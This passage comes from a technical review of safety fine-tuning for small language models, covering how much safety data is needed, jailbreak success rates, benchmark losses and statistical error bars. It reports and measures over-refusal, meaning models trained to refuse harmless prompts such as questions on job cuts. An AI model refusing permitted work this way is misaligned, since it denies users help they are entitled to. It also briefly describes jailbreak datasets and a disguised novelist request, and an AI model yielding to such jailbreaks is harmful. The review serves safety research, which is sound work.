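The two curves do not isolate the effect of data volume, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge. They fixed the number of passes through the data at two, so larger sets meant more training steps. With a batch size of 256, two passes give 2 steps for 100 pairs (less than one full batch); about 8 for 1,000; 42 to 44 for 5,406, depending on whether the last partial batch counts; and about 490 for 63,094.

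The flat start of both curves may only show that two training steps are too few to change the model much, whatever the data contains. The trial used the AdamW optimizer, which usually moves each trained parameter by no more than about the learning rate at each step. The learning rate peaked at 0.00005, so two steps move a parameter by at most about 0.0001. Over 490 steps, with a learning rate that shrinks towards zero, the limit is about 0.012, more than a hundred times as far.

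Another result from the same study supports this reading. Guan and colleagues also tested a method that leaves the model's weights alone and trains a small add-on network to shift its internal activations towards those typical of safe answers. Ten passes over 200 filtered pairs, in batches of 4 to 8, gave the add-on 250 to 500 training steps. It brought the ASR down to 27.4%, compared with 33.5% for DPO, which took two steps on the same amount of filtered data. The 200 pairs evidently contain useful information that DPO did not extract in those two steps. With 1,000 filtered pairs and 8 steps, DPO overtook the add-on method.

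The number of training steps does not explain the advantage of filtering, because runs with equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered pairs took equal numbers of steps. At 2,000 pairs, both runs took about 16 steps, and the ASR was 12.8% with filtered pairs and 26.3% with unfiltered ones.

An equal-compute trial would separate the effect of data volume from that of training length by fixing the number of steps and varying only the number of distinct pairs. At 44 steps, every run would process 11,264 pairs, counting repeats. Training would pass over a set of 100 pairs about 113 times, a set of 1,000 about 11 times and the set of 5,406 about twice.

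If 1,000 filtered pairs then brought the ASR close to zero, the developer could collect fewer pairs and train on them for longer, which takes little compute for a small model. If the ASR stayed near 24%, the model would need a wider range of examples rather than more repetition of the old ones. Heavy repetition can make a model memorise its training pairs, so a fair trial would also tune the learning rate and stopping point for each amount of data.

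Such a trial could also help explain the alignment tax. If curvature causes the tax, general ability should fall more the further the weights move, even when the number of different examples stays the same. In the existing runs, the distance the weights move and the number of different examples increase together.

### Letting the model supply its own examples

Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, trained four chat models with 1 to 2 billion parameters: Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their method, Self-MOA, does without human labels. It repeats a cycle:

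1. A rewriting model turns harmful prompts into new ones and disguises their intent.
2. The model in training writes several answers to each.
3. One automatic judge scores the answers for safety and another scores them for helpfulness.
4. Answers with sufficiently different scores become preference pairs.
5. Once about 1,000 pairs have accumulated, the model trains on them with a variant of DPO that weighs safety at 0.99 and helpfulness at 0.01. The next cycle then looks for weaknesses in the updated model.

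The four models went through five to eight of these training stages. For comparison, Saha and colleagues trained copies on about 70,000 human-labelled pairs with the same variant of DPO. They report that Self-MOA used 6 to 11 times less data, which implies about 6,400 to 11,700 pairs in total, so each stage must have used somewhat more than 1,000 pairs.

On a group of attack prompts, many of them from the test sets of Bianchi and colleagues, the average safety score was 41.2% better than for the starting models and 17.1% better than for the models trained on 70,000 pairs. On SALAD-Bench, a collection of more than 21,000 harmful questions, it was 35.0% and 12.3% better. These are relative changes in an automatic judge's score, not drops in ASR, so they can't be compared with the figures from Guan and colleagues. General benchmark scores stayed roughly level.

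Human raters found a smaller advantage. On a scale where 5 is safest, Self-MOA averaged 3.50 and training on the larger set averaged 3.24. Almost the whole gap comes from Gemma-2-2B, where the scores were 3.20 and 2.13. Averaged over the other three models, the scores are almost equal, and the larger set gave the safer model in two of them. Each score comes from 30 prompts, with one rater per prompt. The human ratings therefore support the claim that several thousand self-generated pairs can match 70,000 human-labelled ones, but only weakly support the claim that they are better.

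Before the trial, Saha and colleagues removed the four models' existing safety training by fine-tuning them on 15,582 harmful questions with harmful answers. This gave the models a comparable start and left a lot of room for improvement, but it limits what a developer can learn from the trial about how much safety data to use. Saha and colleagues warn that the method may perform differently on a model that still has its safety training, as is usual when adapting a released chat model.

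The source of the data changed as well as its amount. The smaller sets contained new attacks aimed at each model's current weaknesses, while the 70,000 pairs were fixed in advance. Even within Self-MOA, later stages have more pairs, more training and newer prompts.

The amount of training per pair also differed greatly from that in the study by Guan and colleagues. Saha and colleagues used batches of 4 and ten passes, so a stage with 900 training pairs (after they set aside a tenth for validation) takes about 2,250 steps. Guan and colleagues trained their model for 8 steps on a thousand pairs.

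### Volume trials at 7 to 9 billion parameters

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) used DPO to make four released chat models more resistant to jailbreaks. Two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, are close in size to the small models, and the other two have 70 and 72 billion parameters. Each training pair consisted of a rejected answer, which was a harmful answer from the model itself, and a preferred answer from one of two unrelated models. A safer model gives fewer harmful answers and so yields fewer pairs. The four training sets had between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs.

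The tests used jailbreaks and topics that were not in the training data. Three of the models made most of their gains within the first 2,000 samples, but Qwen-2.5-7B kept improving roughly in proportion to the amount of data. Overall, the attack success rate fell by 10 to 30 percentage points.

Model family affected the response to training more than size did. Llama-3.1-8B needed only 1,000 samples to become safer than Qwen-2.5-72B, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found no explanation in the published accounts of the two families. They also varied the number of topics and jailbreak styles in the training data. Greater variety sometimes helped, but less than adding samples did.

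They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-72B on larger sets of up to 100,000 samples. At 50,000, the Llama model refused up to 35% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench and 70% of those in its harder subset, while the Qwen model's refusal rate stayed stable. To reach these amounts, they had to add unlabelled data from other sources, so the quality of the data may have changed along with the volume. Still, the results show that large amounts of safety data can make a model refuse harmless prompts, and that the amount at which this happens differs between models.

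In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested different amounts of safety data to decide how large to make a new dataset. They first taught the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 base model to follow instructions, without any deliberate safety training, and then applied SFT with 600 to 1,800 safety examples. The share of unsafe answers fell from 2.75% with 600 examples to 1.00% with 1,000, but only to 0.70% with 1,800. Over-refusal stayed between 11.4% and 13.0%.

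The curve flattens partly because few unsafe answers were left to eliminate. Increasing the training examples from 1,000 to 1,800 led to six fewer unsafe answers on the 2,000 test prompts. The test prompts also came from the same dataset as the training examples, which makes the test easier than one with unfamiliar attacks. Since the trial began at 600 examples, it doesn't show whether 100 would have achieved most of the effect.

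A second comparison in the study uses much more data. Li, Yu and colleagues trained two models on 2,400 random examples from each of three datasets and on each full dataset, with the same settings throughout. One was the Llama model from the first trial, and the other was Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which has 9 billion parameters. They tested the trained models on six sets of harmful prompts from other sources. The table shows the average share of unsafe answers.

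| Dataset | Llama, 2,400 examples | Llama, full dataset | Qwen, 2,400 examples | Qwen, full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge (19,000) | 2.3% | 2.0% | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| TRIDENT-Core (26,000) | 3.1% | 2.5% | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| WildJailbreak (262,000) | 17.7% | 10.8% | 10.2% | 10.1% |

Going from 2,400 to 262,000 WildJailbreak examples helped the Llama model considerably but the Qwen model hardly at all, even though training on the full dataset took over a hundred times as many steps. Both models gave fewer unsafe answers after training on 2,400 examples from either TRIDENT set than after training on all of WildJailbreak. The choice of dataset mattered more than its size, as it also did in Guan and colleagues' experiments at 1.5 billion parameters.

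*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) studied models that use only part of their weights for each token. In these models too, training on 25% to 50% of the available jailbreak examples was usually about as effective as training on all of them.

### Why a few hundred and several thousand can both be right

The main trials differ in almost every way that could affect how much safety data is needed. This section gives the number of training steps for 1,000 safety examples so that training can be compared across trials.

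| Trial | Starting model | Training | Steps with 1,000 safety examples | Test prompts | Amount that gave most of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 7 billion parameters, pretrained only | SFT, mixed with 20,000 ordinary examples | About 650 | Direct requests | 500 to 1,000 |
| Li, Yu and colleagues | 8 billion, follows instructions, no deliberate safety training | SFT | About 250 | New prompts from the training source | About 1,000 |
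| Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues | 7 and 8 billion, safety-trained | DPO | About 125 per pass | Unfamiliar jailbreaks | About 2,000 for Llama, no levelling off for Qwen |
| Saha and colleagues | 1 to 2 billion, safety training removed | Variant of DPO | About 2,500 | Direct and disguised requests | Five to eight stages of 1,000 or more |
| Guan and colleagues | 1.5 billion, already refuses most direct requests | DPO | About 8 | One fixed jailbreak | About 5,000 filtered, no levelling off at 63,094 unfiltered |

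**Starting model.** An assistant that obeys nearly every harmful instruction can improve a great deal by learning to refuse the obvious ones, which takes a few hundred examples. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct already refused those, so Guan and colleagues were measuring progress on the less obvious ones. A model that has stopped refusing harmful instructions may need even less data than one that never learned to. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that as few as 50 safety examples, mixed into other training, restored a low ASR in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

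These trials provide no evidence that small models need more examples because of their size. Guan and colleagues trained three models on the same 5,406 filtered pairs, which reduced the ASR from 34.9% to 0.3% at 1.5 billion parameters, from 29.7% to 0% at 8 billion and from 21.7% to 4.8% at 14 billion. The smallest model had the largest fall, even though it received half as many training steps as the other two. Three models from two families are too few to establish a trend, but the results are evidence against a simple rule that smaller models need more safety data.

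**Training objective and length.** SFT on refusals repeatedly raises the probability of the same few opening phrases, so the model should learn them quickly. DPO trains the model on the difference between two whole answers, which varies from pair to pair in PKU-SafeRLHF. This may be why the SFT trials needed fewer examples. But none of the trials compared SFT and DPO on the same data, and they also differed greatly in the number of training steps. Bianchi and colleagues' model took about 640 steps in the run with 500 safety examples, while Guan and colleagues' took 4 with 500 pairs. The difference in steps alone could account for much of the gap between "a few hundred" and "several thousand" examples.

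Guan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that data quality matters, because filtering changed the result while the model, the objective and the number of steps stayed the same. *DataRx* (2026) likewise finds that adding randomly chosen safety examples during later fine-tuning gives inconsistent protection, and concludes that some examples are much more informative than others. With 1,200 examples, Li, Yu and colleagues got fewer unsafe answers on all six prompt sets when they chose examples that covered many kinds of risk than when they chose at random. A developer who has 60,000 mixed pairs would therefore do better to filter them before collecting more.

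Direct requests may stop producing harmful answers with much less safety data than jailbreaks require. Without added safety data, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave about 19 harmful answers to the direct StrongREJECT questions and 109 under the jailbreak. If a few hundred safety pairs had removed most of the 19, a developer using only direct questions would have concluded that a few hundred were enough, even though the model could still have failed the jailbreak test about a quarter of the time. This is a conjecture, because Guan and colleagues did not publish results for the direct questions at different amounts of safety data. A developer could easily check it by running both tests on every model in the series.

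## General benchmarks before and after safety training

Most trials that varied the amount of safety data measured only how safe the models became, not whether they got worse in other ways. Three studies that include models of 1 to 3 billion parameters also ran general benchmarks before and after safety training. Most scores changed by less than 4 points, and some rose. In one of these studies, a 1.5-billion-parameter model kept its scores on knowledge and arithmetic, but the share of harmless questions it refused rose from 48% to 69%.

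### What refusal training alone costs

In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three released chat models on harmful prompts paired with direct safe answers, the usual form of refusal training. They used this training as a baseline for their own method. The table gives the models' accuracy in percent before and after it.

| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
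| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.08 → 57.50 | 60.28 → 58.29 | 63.84 → 63.00 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.60 → 61.91 | 70.20 → 68.30 | 75.97 → 74.22 | −2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.37 → 56.86 | 66.70 → 63.21 | 70.19 → 66.22 | −3.0 |

All nine scores fell after safety training, by an average of 2.1 points. Llama-3.2-3B solved about 52 fewer of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, and Qwen2.5-1.5B solved about 11 fewer. The smallest model's scores fell the least, although the theories of limited storage and crowded representations both predict that small models lose the most. Three models are too few to refute those theories, and the difference between the two 3-billion-parameter models suggests that model family matters as well as size.

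Llama's lower GSM8K score after refusal training probably reflects a real loss of skill, with the model still writing out its working but making more mistakes in it. Refusals or shortened working could also lower the score, but they would make the answers shorter, and Llama's average GSM8K answer grew from 229 to 253 tokens. After the training, it answered plainly harmful questions in about 22 tokens on average. Refusing 4% of the arithmetic problems that briefly would have shortened its average GSM8K answer by about 8 tokens.

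The training made the models safer. On WildJailbreak, a set of 2,000 harmful requests written to get past refusals, the attack success rate fell from 42.8% to 23.3% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 46.7% to 18.5% for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 32.5% to 12.7% for Llama.

### EASE: reasoning only about likely jailbreaks

Shi and colleagues wanted better protection against jailbreaks at a lower cost. An existing method, deliberative alignment, trains a model to reason in writing about a safety policy before it answers. The model then reasons about every prompt, including harmless ones, which is slow on a phone. EASE trains a small model to reason only when a prompt resembles a jailbreak:

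1. The team sorts 10,000 plainly harmful prompts into eight categories, such as violence and privacy, each with a written policy. A teacher model receives each prompt with its policy and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A separate safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, screens out harmful answers.
2. The small model trains on the prompts, reasoning and answers for three passes. The team leaves out the policy text, so the model has to learn the policy from the reasoning. This completes the first phase.
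3. The team gives the original small model 10,000 jailbreak prompts and records which ones draw harmful answers.
4. The model from step 2 trains for one pass on a calibration mix. It contains 1,500 of the successful jailbreaks with the teacher's reasoning, 1,000 plainly harmful prompts with direct refusals, and 1,750 general requests with direct answers.

The teacher is DeepSeek-Qwen-14B-Distill, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Shi and colleagues tried several teachers for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Reasoning models taught it better than ordinary chat models did, and smaller reasoning models taught it better than larger ones. They suggest that a small student can't follow the reasoning of a much stronger teacher. But a 7-billion-parameter teacher was too weak. It sometimes complied with harmful prompts, and its student did worse even after the classifier had removed those answers.

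The next table shows results averaged over the three small models. DAN is a collection of jailbreaks from online platforms, and the WildChat prompts are malicious requests that real users sent to ChatGPT.

| | Released model | Refusal training | Deliberative alignment | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, StrongREJECT | 3.9% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| ASR, WildJailbreak | 40.7% | 18.2% | 11.3% | 5.2% |
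| ASR, DAN | 11.2% | 7.5% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| ASR, WildChat | 33.9% | 21.0% | 15.7% | 10.8% |
| MMLU | 60.4 | 58.8 | 59.3 | 59.6 |
| HellaSwag | 65.7 | 63.3 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| GSM8K | 70.0 | 67.8 | 69.3 | 69.9 |
| Tokens per HellaSwag answer | 31 | 29 | 330 | 33 |
| Tokens per GSM8K answer | 234 | 239 | 328 | 247 |
| Tokens per WildJailbreak answer | 660 | 207 | 583 | 348 |

EASE lowered the three general scores by 0.4 points on average. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU fell from 58.08 to 57.71 and HellaSwag from 60.28 to 59.40, while GSM8K rose from 63.84 to 64.29. The model's attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 42.8% to 6.9%.

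The EASE models reasoned about roughly 80% of the WildJailbreak prompts and none of the benchmark questions, so they used about a tenth as many tokens as the deliberative alignment models to answer a HellaSwag question. Their answers to jailbreaks were longer than those of the refusal-trained models but shorter than those of the released models, which often complied at length.

Part of the gain on WildJailbreak may be due to the 1,500 calibration jailbreaks, which come from that dataset's training set. But the protection also carried over to other attacks. When Shi and colleagues applied three further jailbreak methods to 50 harmful prompts, the released models gave harmful answers to 12% to 44% of them, and the EASE models to 0% to 6%.

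The general scores are harder to compare because the training data may have differed. The EASE models were trained on 1,750 general requests, with answers from a 14-billion-parameter chat model. Shi and colleagues describe the refusal baseline's training data as harmful prompts with direct answers and mention no general data. The general examples alone could have protected the EASE models' scores.

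Results for deliberative alignment can roughly separate the two effects. Shi and colleagues mention no general data for it either, and it lowered the scores by 0.9 points on average. If it had none, replacing refusals with reasoning accounts for about 1.2 of the 1.7 points between refusal training and EASE, and the general examples and the rest of the calibration account for the other half point or so. A refusal baseline with the same 1,750 requests would settle the question.

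Shi and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, and their description of the calibration mix mentions no harmless prompts that sound dangerous. In one of their printed examples, a user claiming to be a novelist asks for a threatening letter. The EASE model's reasoning includes the possibility that the purpose may be academic, but the model still refuses, citing a strict policy. The request was a jailbreak, so the refusal was intended, but the model might refuse a real novelist for the same reason.

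### Stable scores and many more refusals

Guan and colleagues measured over-refusal in three models before and after the DPO training on 5,406 filtered pairs. This training almost eliminated jailbreaks at 1.5 billion parameters. They used a judge model to identify which of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest each chat model refused or largely avoided answering. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
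|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.6 → 69.2 | 57.6 → 58.2 | 61.5 → 62.5 | 66.0 → 66.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8 → 8.8 | 65.2 → 62.4 | 80.5 → 80.0 | 82.0 → 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.2 → 5.2 | 75.0 → 75.2 | 94.5 → 94.5 | 76.0 → 70.0 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores on the three benchmarks did not fall after safety training, but it refused 173 of the 250 harmless prompts, up from 119. The 8-billion-parameter model refused five fewer harmless prompts than before, and the 14-billion-parameter model refused five more. Over-refusal rose by an average of 7 percentage points across the three models, and the smallest model accounts for all of that rise.

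The starting refusal rate of 47.6% partly reflects how provocative the XSTest prompts are. In a separate check with 200 harmless prompts, the same released model refused only 22% to 24%. The rise in refusals is therefore more informative for a developer than the starting rate.

The scores that Guan and colleagues give for single models are all multiples of 0.2 points on MMLU, 0.5 on GSM8K and 2 on HumanEval, which suggests samples of about 500, 200 and 50 questions. If so, after safety training the smallest model answered three more MMLU questions correctly and solved two more GSM8K problems, while the 14-billion-parameter model solved three fewer HumanEval problems, a drop of 6 points. Samples this small could easily miss losses of 1 or 2 points, like those Shi and colleagues found at 1.5 billion parameters.

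However, a large loss of knowledge would have been visible. Guan and colleagues used the same 5,406 pairs to train their add-on network, which shifts the model's activations. With the add-on, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's MMLU score fell from 57.6 to 43.2, while its GSM8K score stayed at 61.5. DPO therefore damaged the model's knowledge far less than the add-on did.

Differences in training may explain why every score fell in one study and the scores held steady in the other. Guan and colleagues trained a LoRA correction with DPO for a little over 40 steps. Shi and colleagues give settings for EASE's first phase that come to nearly 1,900 steps, and they may have used similar settings for refusal training.

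Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, compared SFT and DPO on the same jailbreak prompts. They trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B on 4,000 safety examples. SFT lowered MMLU from 70.4 to 67.2 and MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, from 71.2 to 60.4. DPO lowered them to 70.0 and 66.4. SFT also made the model much safer than DPO did, with an ASR on WildJailbreak of 0.05% against 16.0%, so its larger losses on the benchmarks may partly reflect its stronger effect on safety.

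### Self-MOA and the choice of baseline

Saha and colleagues tested four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters with Self-MOA, their method of training on a model's answers to newly generated attacks. They first removed each model's existing safety training, so there are two possible "before" scores. The table gives each model's accuracy originally, after this removal, and after Self-MOA, in that order.

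| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 57.5 / 55.0 / 55.8 | 53.7 / 56.3 / 60.0 | 69.5 / 69.9 / 74.0 | 64.0 / 67.6 / 65.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 39.0 / 39.2 / 39.8 | 43.4 / 44.7 / 46.6 | 58.8 / 60.3 / 60.2 | 43.6 / 50.5 / 45.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 46.1 / 45.4 / 45.8 | 45.2 / 46.6 / 48.9 | 59.5 / 60.5 / 63.2 | 60.2 / 60.4 / 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.1 / 60.0 / 59.0 | 50.8 / 51.0 / 53.0 | 62.8 / 64.3 / 63.7 | 61.0 / 60.1 / 59.3 |

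WinoGrande tests common sense by having the model fill a blank in a sentence with one of two words or names, so guessing scores 50%. LAMBADA tests whether the model can predict a word that depends on the wider passage.

All four models scored 1.9 to 3.8 points higher on HellaSwag than the reset models, and 0.8 to 5.1 points lower on LAMBADA. MMLU scores differed by less than a point either way. The theory of conflicting gradients predicts mixed results like these, but differences between the tests may also contribute. LAMBADA requires the exact word from running text, so a model that has shifted towards conversation could do worse on it and still recognise a sensible ending in HellaSwag.

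LAMBADA scores rose from the original models' levels in the two Gemma models and fell in the other two. The safety reset alone had raised Gemma-3-1B's score by 6.9 points. Saha and colleagues report an average gain of 2.56% over "base models", their name for the reset models. From their published scores, the gain works out to about 0.6% over the reset models and 2.5% over the originals. A developer with a finished chat model would care most about the change from the original, but Saha and colleagues published no scores for Self-MOA applied directly to the originals.

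Scores are also hard to compare between studies. Shi and colleagues scored the released Qwen2.5-1.5B model at 60.3 on HellaSwag, while Saha and colleagues scored it at 50.8. That gap is larger than any effect of safety training in either study, so measuring the effect requires "before" and "after" scores from the same test set-up.

Saha and colleagues also measured helpfulness on two sets of safe prompts, 50 everyday instructions and 100 questions about physical safety. An automatic scorer rated the Self-MOA models 4.1% less helpful than the reset models. Models trained on about 70,000 human-labelled pairs scored 4.8% lower. These figures don't separate refusals from answers that were merely less useful. The team lists XSTest's 250 safe prompts among its tests but leaves them out of its summary of helpfulness on safe prompts.

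The scorer may also undervalue careful answers. On the attack prompts, it rated the Self-MOA models 9.4% less helpful than the reset models, which often complied. Human raters, who saw 30 safety-test prompts per model, gave slightly higher average helpfulness ratings after Self-MOA (4.53 out of 5, compared with 4.36). They may have credited refusals that offered a safe alternative.

### Why over-refusal escapes these benchmarks

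Questions about algebra or Roman law rarely resemble harmful requests. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) argue in *Who Pays More for Safety?* that ordinary tasks rarely activate a model's safety behaviour, so a lower score on them after safety training reflects side effects such as forgetting.

Counting refusals can miss some of the helpfulness lost in safety training. Yoon and colleagues compared four chat models of 27 to 72 billion parameters with copies from which they had removed the refusal behaviour. When both versions answered a harmless prompt, a judge model's preferences depended mainly on how practical and complete the answers were. Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training makes some answers less informative even when the model doesn't refuse. Their models are far too large to run on a phone, but similar losses could account for part of the 4% fall in helpfulness that Saha and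 colleagues found.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence of how refusals spread to harmless prompts in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, they repeated the recipe from "Safety-Tuned LLaMAs" on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. The model came to refuse over 75% of harmful prompts, but also over 20% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Both rates rose as training went on.

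Lu and colleagues explain this with the geometry of a single training step. If the model trains on a refusal to prompt $x$, the probability that it refuses another prompt $x'$ changes roughly in proportion to a similarity $K$ between the two:

$$\Delta P(\text{refusal} \mid x') \;\propto\; K(x', x)$$

The similarity measures how much the same weight changes affect the model's output on both prompts. It is like the dot product between safety and general gradients, but it compares two prompts instead of two abilities. Lu and colleagues calculated it with 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless ones that sounded harmful, and 25 ordinary ones. The harmful prompts and the harmful-sounding harmless ones were highly similar throughout training.

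One of their examples is a question about how to eliminate jobs at a company, which resembles a request for help "terminating" disliked people. A model that learns to refuse the second becomes more likely to refuse the first. The probability of refusing even an ordinary question about hurricanes reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe the same effect in terms of wording. Harmful training prompts also contain harmless phrases, and the model learns to treat some of them as reasons to refuse.

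Severe over-refusal can lower a model's benchmark score if the model has to write out its answers. When Mou and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on 4,000 refusals and no general data, its MMLU score fell from 54.5 to 9.3. Random guessing would score 25, so lost knowledge cannot explain the result. Mou and colleagues read the outputs of models trained this way and found that the models often refused harmless instructions. The Llama model's HumanEval score fell only from 68.6 to 66.3. If MMLU collapses after safety training, a developer can check for refusals by reading some of the answers before concluding that the model has lost knowledge.

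### Benchmark scores as the safety data grows

None of the three small-model studies plots general scores against the amount of safety data. Guan and colleagues varied the amount from 100 to 63,094 pairs but published only attack success rates for those runs. Saha and colleagues offer a crude comparison of two amounts, in which the pairs also came from different sources. The models trained on about 70,000 human-labelled pairs and the Self-MOA models, trained on 6 to 11 times less data, all scored within a point of the reset models on MMLU.

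Studies of larger models partly fill the gap in data on how benchmark scores change as safety training increases. In "Safety-Tuned LLaMAs", adding up to 2,000 safety examples barely changed a 7-billion-parameter model's scores on three multiple-choice tests, but over-refusal increased. Mou and colleagues divided 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and added training examples for one group per round. They compared DPO on all the weights with SFT using LoRA. The table gives the MMLU score after each round.

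| Rounds of safety data | Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.4 | 70.4 | 54.5 | 54.5 |
| 1 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 53.3 | 54.1 |
| 2 | 70.2 | 70.0 | 52.9 | 53.5 |
| 3 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 44.7 | 53.7 |

Three of the four series are nearly flat. Llama with DPO lost 1.6 points on MMLU over the first two rounds and 8.2 in the third, so its early results did not predict the larger drop. Its MATH-500 score rose from 45.2 to 47.6 in the third round, which makes a general loss of ability unlikely. Refusals or badly formatted answers on MMLU are more plausible causes. Each round also introduced new types of jailbreak, so those added in the third round could have caused the drop, regardless of how many there were.

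Training on more safety data can increase or reduce over-refusal, depending on the kind of data. Li, Yu and colleagues trained models of 8 and 9 billion parameters on either 2,400 random examples from a dataset or the full dataset. Using the full version of either TRIDENT set (19,000 and 26,000 examples), which contain only harmful prompts, raised the share of safe XSTest prompts that the models refused by 3 to 8 points. Using all 262,000 WildJailbreak examples lowered it by 3 to 6 points. WildJailbreak also contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so the full dataset gave the models more examples of how to answer them.

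A single over-refusal score may also combine opposite trends. *SafeMol* (2026), a study of a chemistry model, found that more safety data generally reduced refusals of harmless questions about hazardous molecules but increased refusals of safe laboratory procedures.

Running MMLU, GSM8K and XSTest on 1.5-billion-parameter models like the one Guan and colleagues trained, each with a different amount of safety data, would show how the scores change as that amount grows. Their model gave harmful answers to 12.8% of the jailbreak prompts when trained on 2,000 filtered pairs, and to 0.3% when trained on 5,406. If most of the 54 extra refusals on XSTest appeared between those two amounts, a developer might do better to stop at 2,000 pairs and look for another defence against the remaining jailbreaks.

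## How far the measurements can be trusted

Most of the benchmark changes after safety training were smaller than 4 points. A change of that size can also come from the choice of test questions, the random seed of the training run or errors by the automatic judge. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A developer can estimate part of the uncertainty with a short formula, but finding the judge's errors requires reading some of its judgments.

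### The error bar on a single score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark as a random sample from all the questions that someone could have asked. Another sample would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. For questions that a model gets either right or wrong, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

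where $p$ is the share of correct answers and $n$ is the number of questions. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is 0.4 points on the full MMLU test, 1.3 on GSM8K and nearly 4 on HumanEval. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a HumanEval score of 60% is compatible with anything from about 52% to 68%. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

The difference between two scores is less certain than either score. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$, or about 1.4 times that of one score.

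The largest HellaSwag loss in the refusal-training trial by Shi and colleagues was 3.5 points, for Llama-3.2-3B. On the full set of about 10,000 questions, the standard error of that difference is 0.7 points, so the loss is about five standard errors, far too large for the choice of questions to explain.

The one-point GSM8K gain that Guan and colleagues measured at 1.5 billion parameters is too small to distinguish from noise. Their scores suggest that they tested on about 500 MMLU questions, 200 GSM8K problems and 50 HumanEval problems. With 200 problems, the standard error of the difference is 4.9 points.

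The same model's MMLU score rose by 0.6 points, with a standard error of 3.1. A true loss of 5 points is compatible with that result, so it doesn't show that the training left the score unharmed. The model's over-refusal rate rose from 47.6% to 69.2% on 250 prompts, which is also about five standard errors and so is unlikely to be due to chance. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the 2-point changes in over-refusal could easily be due to chance.

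The standard error formula fails when a rate is close to zero. A model that gives no harmful answers to 313 questions has a standard error of zero, as if its safety were certain, but the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1% (roughly 3 divided by the number of questions).

### Comparing two models on the same questions

The calculations so far treat the two models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. When both answer the same questions, a hard question lowers both scores and mostly cancels out of the difference. Miller therefore recommends calculating the standard error from the question-by-question differences. This gives

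$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\,r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. If the two standard errors are equal, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance. A model and its safety-trained copy should agree far more closely than two unrelated models, so pairing should help more.

Suppose that after safety training a model fails 80 GSM8K problems that it used to solve, and solves 50 that it used to fail. The net loss is 30 of the 1,319 problems, or 2.3 points. If the original model solved about 60%, an unpaired comparison, which treats the two scores as independent, has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the loss could easily be chance. A paired comparison uses the same answers but matches them problem by problem, so only the 130 problems whose result changed contribute noise. The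 standard error of the net loss is then about $\sqrt{130} \approx 11.4$ problems, or 0.9 points. The loss is 2.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance.

The table applies both methods at 60% accuracy. The paired columns assume that training switches 10% of the model's answers between right and wrong. The last column gives the smallest drop in accuracy that a paired test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors.

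| Test | Questions | SE of one score | SE of a difference, unpaired | SE of a difference, paired | Smallest detectable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,079 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| HellaSwag | about 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| MMLU sample | 500 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| GSM8K sample | 200 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 6.3 |
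| HumanEval sample | 50 | 6.9 | 9.8 | 4.5 | 12.5 |

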